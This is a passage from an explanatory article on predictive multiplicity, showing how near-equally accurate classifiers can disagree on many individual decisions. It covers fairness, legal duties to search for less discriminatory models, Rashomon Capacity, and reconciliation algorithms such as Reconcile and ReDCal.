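|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifiers, rearrest | Exact search | 16.8% | 66.4% | 25% |
| Logistic regressions, rearrest | Largest among 1,100 fits | 7% | About 66% or more | About 11% or less |
| Neural networks, enzyme blocking | Average over retrained pairs | 16.1% | 44.2% | 36% |
| Neural networks, pictures (10,000 training examples) | Average, different starting weights | 30.7% | 67.4% | 46% |
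| Neural networks, pictures (longest training) | Average, different seeds | At least 4.2% | 11.2% | At least 38% |
| Copies of a pneumonia classifier | Largest among sampled copies | Under 4.4% | About 8% | About half |

With two labels, errors that both models make account for nearly all of the gap between their disagreement and the upper limit. The COMPAS baseline and the competing model that disagreed with it most made the same errors on roughly a quarter of the people in the data.

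Some shared errors are unavoidable because the outcomes are noisy. D(ε) accounts for this and the limit from error rates does not, so a rival's disagreement can be close to D(ε) even when it is only a quarter of the limit from error rates.

The model class can restrict disagreement further. A linear classifier that flips the people with the smallest margins usually also flips people with larger margins, which uses up more of the tolerance. But in the toy example of Marx and colleagues, linear classifiers still reach the full limit set by error rates.

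Models trained on the same data also tend to learn the same mistakes. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, networks trained on different data disagreed on about 35% of pictures, while networks trained on the same data disagreed on 30% to 31%. Sharing data removed about an eighth of the disagreement, and random differences in starting weights or data order were enough to produce the rest.

Training itself probably has a larger effect, at least in the one case where exact search provides a comparison. On the COMPAS records, linear classifiers could disagree with the baseline on up to 17% of people, but the 1,100 that Marx and colleagues obtained by ordinary fitting disagreed on at most 7%. A developer can learn from retraining how much a replacement model is likely to change decisions, but has to search deliberately for disagreement or calculate a bound to find out how much it could change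 them.

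## Why accuracy alone cannot select a model

A lender that cares about accuracy only to within two percentage points has no reason, on grounds of accuracy, to prefer its best model to one that treats 18% of applicants differently. The general argument has three premises:

1. A developer can measure accuracy, or has reason to care about it, only to within some tolerance ε.
2. Classifiers within that tolerance can disagree on a share D(ε) of cases.
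3. Some of those disagreements matter.

If all three hold, accuracy does not determine which model to use, so the choice depends on either a criterion the developer sets or an accident such as the random seed.

The argument works only because some classifier reaches D(ε). If none did, all the good models could agree almost perfectly, even with a high upper bound. In the five-group population, for example, the error rates allow 38.8% disagreement at a tolerance of 2%, but no near-optimal classifier differs from the baseline on more than 18% of people.

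Black and colleagues trace the view that accuracy alone can select a model to two assumptions, that accuracy is the main measure of a model's quality and that the most accurate models do not differ in ways that matter. They think the second assumption comes from the fact that the Bayes-optimal classifier is unique if no case is equally likely to belong to either class. They prove that as a model's error rate approaches the Bayes-optimal rate, its predictions must approach those of the Bayes-optimal classifier. But they argue that real models are too far from this limit for the result to help. Developers also often gain accuracy by using more complex models, which are more sensitive to random choices in training, so more accurate models can disagree more.

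### How precisely a test set measures accuracy

A developer who knew every classifier's exact accuracy over the whole population could use it to choose the Bayes-optimal classifier, with only exact ties left undecided. *Rashomon Capacity* cites an argument by Creel and Hellman that using a classifier is morally unobjectionable if it is provably the most accurate. In practice, developers estimate accuracy on a test set, where only the cases on which two models disagree help show which is more accurate.

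In the two-by-two table of right and wrong answers, the disagreement rate is d = b + c and the baseline's lead in accuracy is g = c − b. When g is small, the measured lead on n cases has a standard error of about √(d/n). For an 80% chance of detecting the lead at the 5% significance level, g must be about 2.8 standard errors, so

$$n\approx\frac{7.85\,d}{g^2}.$$

The table applies this to the five-group population, using the rival that disagrees most at each tolerance.

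| Baseline's lead | Disagreement | Labelled cases needed | Chance that the rival scores higher on 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 18% | 3,500 | 6% |
| 1 point | 13% | 10,200 | 18% |
| 0.5 points | 10.5% | 33,000 | 30% |
| 0.1 points | 2.5% | 196,000 | 38% |

When two rivals lose the same amount of accuracy, the one that changes fewer decisions is easier to tell from the baseline. Flipping everyone's answer at the same rate also lowers accuracy by two points, but it changes only 3.2% of answers, so about 620 labels would be enough to detect the loss.

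With evenly spread margins, a test on 10,000 labels would not reliably show that a rival is less accurate if it disagrees on about 15% of cases. With a million labels, that figure falls only to about 3%, because it shrinks in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of labels. These figures also assume that the developer chose one rival in advance. Testing many rivals on the same data requires a stricter significance level and more labels.

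*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022) recommends choosing a tolerance that reflects this uncertainty, for example by recalculating performance on random resamples of the data. A tolerance can also reflect how much performance a company is willing to give up. Dai and colleagues report that case studies suggest companies searching for fairer models have accepted losses of about two percentage points. For such a company, accuracy alone cannot select a model, however large the test set is.

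### Whether ordinary models disagree enough

To build the rival that reaches D(ε), a developer would have to know the true probabilities and deliberately flip the closest cases. This is a good reason not to treat D(ε) as a forecast of what retraining will do. But accuracy alone still cannot select a model if some models that a developer might plausibly use are close in accuracy and give different answers.

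Even restricted model classes contain near-optimal models that disagree on many predictions. Among linear classifiers for the COMPAS records, an exact search found one whose accuracy was within 1% of the best classifier's but whose predictions differed from it on 17% of cases. *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* (Ali, Lahoti and Gummadi, 2021) illustrates the problem with an invented dataset of two features and two demographic groups, drawn as triangles and circles. Two classifiers are each 80% accurate but disagree on 29% of cases, so they share errors on only 5.5%. The false positive rate for triangles is 32 percentage points higher than for circles with one classifier and 25 points lower with the other. Accuracy gives no reason to choose either classifier, but the choice determines which group has the higher false positive rate.

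A developer can sometimes find the conflicts without an exhaustive search. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) found that small sets of trained models closely approximated the ambiguity of a collection of roughly two million near-optimal decision trees. The small sets worked because their models differed in both training data and settings, and the paper attributes their diversity to that combination, not to the number of models. By contrast, the 1,100 logistic regressions that missed most of the conflicts on the COMPAS records differed only in their penalties on large weights.

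If a developer's actual candidate models make the same prediction for nearly everyone, the choice between them hardly matters. But the developer has to compare the predictions to know this, because similar accuracy doesn't guarantee agreement.

### Whether flips on uncertain cases matter

The rival model that disagrees most with the baseline flips the cases with predicted probabilities closest to 50%. These flips are arguably harmless, since the baseline was little better than chance on those people.

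The margin measures only how much a flip lowers expected accuracy. Flipping the prediction for an applicant with a 52% chance of defaulting barely changes expected accuracy, but it determines whether that applicant gets the loan. Flips with small margins can also have a large combined effect on a group. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 people in the five-group population are women, and the baseline rejects 80 of them who each have a 52% chance of defaulting. Approving all 80 would raise the approval rate for women by 16 percentage points and reduce expected accuracy by only 0.32 points.

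Dai and colleagues chose which predictions to flip in benchmark datasets so that two groups would receive positive predictions at the same rate. The groups were defined by sex in German Credit and Adult, and by age in Heritage Health. They could remove the disparity completely at a tolerance below 0.5% in German Credit and Heritage Health, and at just over 2% in Adult.

Picking near-optimal labellings at random did much worse. In German Credit, at a tolerance of 2%, taking the fairest of 40 random labellings would reduce the disparity by about 46%. In Heritage Health, random labellings were not very effective, although random linear models did better. A developer who wants a fairer model therefore has good reason to search for one directly.

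These results show how large a reduction the probabilities permit, but a lender could not easily deploy the method. It flips labels case by case, uses each person's group membership, and relies on estimated probabilities. A trained model that has to work on new applicants may not achieve the same reduction.

#### The debate over less discriminatory alternatives

These findings matter in US disparate impact cases, which Dai and colleagues described in 2025 as having three steps. First, a plaintiff shows that a company's decisions in lending, housing or employment favour one protected group over another. The company can then answer that its method is a business necessity, for example because it needs the most accurate model available. The plaintiff can still win by showing that another method meets the same need with less disparity.

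If models with nearly equal accuracy affect groups differently, accuracy is a weak defence for choosing one over another. In 2022 Black and colleagues pointed to official commentary on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US lending law, that applied this reasoning to creditors. They concluded that a lender takes a legal risk if it does not adopt the least discriminatory of its equally accurate models. In a later paper, Black and others argued that companies should have to search for such a model before deployment.

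Opponents of a broad duty can argue that the search is difficult. Laufer and colleagues proved that finding the fairest near-optimal model is computationally hard in general, and warned that such a model may not stay fair on new data. Dai and colleagues avoid the computational problem by treating special cases, such as equal rates of positive predictions, and Gillis and colleagues developed a search for linear models.

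Legal scholars also disagree about whether a developer may use protected characteristics to reduce a disparity. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from considering sex or race in a decision, and the flips in the German Credit dataset depend on sex. A company could train many models without that information and use it only to compare them afterwards, but this kind of random search gave mixed results. The legal scholar Pauline Kim argues that choosing the less discriminatory of two equally accurate models needs no special justification, because nobody was entitled to the other model.

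#### What a rejected applicant can object to

If nobody is entitled to a particular model, as Kim argues, a rejected applicant cannot object merely because another model would have approved the loan. Creel and Hellman similarly hold that arbitrary decisions are a problem mainly when every lender uses the same algorithm, so that a person arbitrarily rejected by one lender is rejected by all. On this view, disagreement between lenders' models is an advantage, because someone rejected by one lender can try another.

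Black and colleagues accept that advantage but think a lender still owes the applicant a reason for using this model rather than another. Accuracy is not a sufficient reason when an equally accurate model would have approved the application. They separate arbitrary choices, which nobody considered or perhaps even noticed, from random choices, which someone deliberately left to chance. Ali and colleagues propose a random choice in which a lottery picks the classifier for each decision, with odds that equalise the groups' expected error rates on the cases where the models conflict. Most people whose cases are ambiguous then have some chance of a favourable decision, and everyone else's decision stays the same.

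### When a fairness criterion leaves the choice open

Adding a second criterion, such as fairness, doesn't necessarily reduce the choice to one model. In *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) trained random forests to predict students' performance, changing only the random seed. The forests mostly agreed. The researchers then adjusted each forest with a standard method for making error rates more equal across groups. This reduced accuracy only slightly, and the adjusted models had similar accuracy and fairness. But for about 20% of students, predictions now varied across seeds almost as much as coin tosses would.

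A fairness constraint only removes models from consideration, but it can create a tie by removing the most accurate one. In one example, a classifier compares a single number with a threshold, and a threshold of zero is uniquely the most accurate but violates the constraint. The best thresholds that satisfy the constraint lie on either side of zero, and they are equally accurate and equally fair. Anyone whose number falls between these two thresholds is classified differently depending on which one the developer picks.

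Long and colleagues also prove that perfect fairness, in the sense of equal accuracy across groups, is compatible with extreme ambiguity. For example, if ten models are each wrong on a different tenth of the cases, and each model's errors are spread equally across groups, then every model is 90% accurate for every group, yet every case receives conflicting predictions. The construction assumes that a model's errors can fall on any cases, which noisy outcomes would prevent.

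Their remedy is to average the scores of many models. They prove that the chance of two such averages disagreeing falls exponentially as the number of models in each grows. Averaging makes decisions more consistent, but the developer still has to choose which models to include and how to weight them.

### Using a finer score than accuracy

Accuracy counts only whether a prediction falls on the right side of the threshold. A developer could try to break ties with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the labels, which are 1 or 0. On a case with true probability η, a prediction of p has an expected squared error of

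$$(p-\eta)^2+\eta(1-\eta).$$

The second term is the same for every model, so the true probabilities give the lowest possible Brier score. A model's excess over that minimum, written ω, is the average of (p − η)². An excess of 0.002 means that the root-mean-square difference between the model's probabilities and the true ones is about 4.5 percentage points.

This fixes most probabilities fairly closely but leaves many decisions open. To flip a case, a model has to move its probability across 0.5, a distance of M/2 from η. That adds at least M²/4 to the squared error, so a rival that flips cases with probability φ must satisfy

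$$\mathbb{E}[M^2\varphi]\le 4\omega.$$

This is the same as the earlier problem except that the margins are squared, so the solution is again to flip the predictions with the smallest margins first. For the 1,000 people in the five groups, an excess of 0.002 gives a budget of 8.

| Group | Squared margin | People flipped | Budget used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.0016 | 100 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 0.04 | 100 | 4.00 |
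| 70% | 0.16 | 24 | 3.84 |

The rival can therefore flip 224 people, or 22.4%, by giving each of them a probability just on the other side of 0.5.

It would lose 3.4 points of accuracy, so a developer might require both a good Brier score and good accuracy. In this population, that does not help, because the rival that flips predictions for 18% of people at a tolerance of 2% can easily meet both requirements. Its excess Brier score can be as low as 0.00084, against a minimum possible score of 0.124.

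The Brier score is not always better than accuracy at detecting that a rival is worse. A calculation like the one for accuracy shows that detecting this rival's excess Brier score would take about 9,000 labelled cases, compared with 3,500 for its loss of accuracy. Its probabilities differ from the baseline's by at most 10 points, so the differences in squared error are small and hard to distinguish from noise.

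With evenly spread margins, the maximum share of flips is the cube root of 12ω, or 28.8% for an excess ω of 0.002. Halving this maximum requires reducing the excess by a factor of eight, but reducing the loss of accuracy by only a factor of four.

A model with a good average score can also make large errors on individual cases. Watson-Daniels and colleagues give an example with 400 simulated cases and two logistic regressions. The models give the same yes/no answers and have almost the same cross-entropy loss, 0.41 and 0.42. Yet for one case, the first model estimates a risk of 9.3% and the second 40%. A doctor who orders a test when the risk is above 20% would test this patient if using the second model but not the first.

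#### Rashomon Capacity

*Rashomon Capacity* proposes a measure of such conflicts that uses the probabilities themselves. Each near-optimal model gives a case a list of probabilities, one for each of the c possible labels. The measure assigns weights to the models and finds the single list that is closest to all of theirs on average. It calculates distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It then chooses the weights that make this average distance as large as possible. If the result is C bits, the Rashomon Capacity is

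$$2^{C}.$$

The capacity is 1 if all the models give the same probabilities. It reaches c if, for each label, some model assigns it probability 1. C is also the capacity of a communication channel in information theory, where it measures how much one can learn about the input (here, which model produced the label) from the output (the label).

The measure distinguishes slight disagreements from serious ones. If two models give probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51, the capacity computed from their yes/no answers is 2, but the capacity computed from their probabilities is barely above 1. For probabilities of 0.10 and 0.85, the latter capacity is about 1.37.

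The paper acknowledges that capacity values can be hard to interpret. For example, estimates of 9.3% and 40% have a capacity of only about 1.07, although the difference could easily change a decision. The paper recommends reporting capacity for both probabilities and final answers.

For any one case, at most c models are enough to show the full capacity, where c is the number of labels, however many near-optimal models there are. With two labels, a developer could show an applicant the models with the highest and lowest scores. Covering everyone takes more models, but on the COMPAS records, ten models captured most of the variation among 163.

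A high capacity means that models with similar accuracy, or even similar training loss, can give the same person different predictions. It does not determine which prediction the developer should use.

### Reconciling conflicting models

When two models disagree, a developer can use the disagreement to improve them instead of choosing between them. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) gives an algorithm, Reconcile, that does this. If Reconcile always worked in practice, it would undermine the argument that accuracy alone cannot select a model, because a substantial disagreement would be evidence that at least one of the models could be improved.

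Suppose the models' probabilities differ by more than u on a share s of cases. Reconcile repeats these steps:

1. Divide those cases into the ones where the first model gives the higher probability and the ones where the second does. At least one of these groups contains a share s/2 or more of all cases.
2. Compare each model's average prediction in each group with the observed share of cases that have label 1. The two models' averages differ by more than u, so at least one of them is wrong by more than u/2.
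3. Choose the model and group with the largest error, weighted by the group's size, and shift that model's predictions in the group by its average error.

For example, two credit models might disagree about 200 of 1,000 applicants, giving them average repayment probabilities of 70% and 50%. If 62% of the 200 repay, the second model is further off, so Reconcile raises its predictions for them by 12 points. This lowers the second model's Brier score by 0.2 × 0.12², or about 0.003.

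Each shift lowers the Brier score by at least su²/8, or half that if the algorithm rounds its corrections. The score cannot fall below zero, so the process must stop, and it stops only when the models are within u of each other on all but a share s of cases. For u = 0.1, s = 5% and two models with Brier scores of 0.125, the process is guaranteed to stop within 8,000 shifts.

*Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* tested the Reconcile algorithm on five datasets commonly used in fairness research, including COMPAS and German Credit. The algorithm converged quickly and left the models nearly identical. The paper also reconciles many models one after another, which provides two guarantees that simple averaging does not. A few inaccurate models do not spoil the result as long as the collection includes one good model, and if one model is accurate for a sufficiently large minority group,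 the others become accurate for that group too.

Roth and colleagues conclude that when two equally accurate models disagree substantially, at least one can be improved. They attribute multiplicity to restricted model classes. Their Reconcile algorithm can produce corrected models outside the original class, so it can improve on the tied linear classifiers in the toy example of Marx and colleagues.

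This is compatible with D(ε), because the rival that reaches this bound can always be improved by undoing its flips, but it is difficult to get enough evidence to do so. In the five-group population, that rival can give probabilities just below 0.5 where the baseline gives 0.52 and 0.60. If u is above 0.1, Reconcile does not correct these differences, and the two classifiers still disagree on 18% of people.

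Setting u low enough to correct the 52% group as well would require a lot of labelled data. The guarantee needs on the order of 1/(s³u²) fresh labelled cases, ignoring logarithmic factors, or about 2.5 million when s = 10% and u = 0.02. A developer who already suspected the right group could test it with far fewer.

#### When agreement makes decisions worse

Du, Ngo and Wu (2024), in *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making*, show that Reconcile can improve predicted probabilities while making the decisions based on them worse. The table adapts their example to two equally common kinds of patient. The first kind never has the disease, the second always does, and a hospital treats anyone whose predicted probability of disease is above 0.5.

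| | True probability | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 1 after Reconcile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First kind of patient | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Second kind of patient | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Brier score | | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Correct treatment decisions | | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Model 1's average prediction is 0.3, but half the patients have the disease, so Reconcile adds 0.2 to all its predictions. The models then agree perfectly and Model 1 has a better Brier score, but the hospital now treats every healthy patient and no sick ones.

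Du and colleagues propose an alternative, ReDCal, that looks for conflicting decisions instead of conflicting probabilities. It finds a set of cases where the models' predictions lead to different actions and checks which model is more wrong about how much better one action is than the other. Like Reconcile, it corrects that model's average prediction on the set. It then adjusts that model's predictions further within the set, separately for the cases assigned to each action, so that its estimates of the loss from each action are about right on average. Du and colleagues prove that ReDCal improves the Brier score of any model it corrects, increases the expected loss from decisions only slightly, if at all, and leaves few conflicting decisions.

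They tested ReDCal on ordinary photographs and on images of skin lesions. For the lesions, two networks, each about 88% accurate, informed the choice of whether to treat. On new images, ReDCal reduced decision losses more than Reconcile did, although it improved the Brier score less. Reconcile sometimes increased decision losses.

ReDCal's guarantee also excludes close calls. It counts a conflict only if, by at least one model's predictions, that model's action is better than the other's by more than a threshold the developer sets. For a yes/no decision in which both kinds of error are equally bad, the difference between the actions is the predicted margin. With a threshold of 0.2, none of the 180 flips in the 52% and 60% groups count. A lower threshold would include more of them but require more data.

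Another approach gives up some accuracy for consistency. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) includes one such method, which uses validation data to correct models. A developer who adopts it selects for consistency as well as accuracy, and has to decide how much accuracy to give up.

#### People whose predictions still conflict

Roth and colleagues consider a person they call Kasey, who is among the 1% of people on whom two models still disagree after being reconciled. They cannot say what Kasey's true probability is, because their method guarantees that the models will agree on most people but not that the predictions will be correct for anyone. But because so few people are in Kasey's position, an institution could send these cases to a panel of experts or give each person the more favourable prediction.

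They also describe a way for people to contest a model after deployment. A challenger names a group for which the model's average prediction seems wrong. If the group is large enough and the data confirm the error, the developer has to correct it. One fixed dataset can support very many such challenges, because the method protects against overfitting to it and each successful correction lowers the model's squared error.

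Having experts review every close call is less practical than having them review the 1% of people in Kasey's position, because 20% of people in the five-group population have probabilities within 10 percentage points of the threshold.
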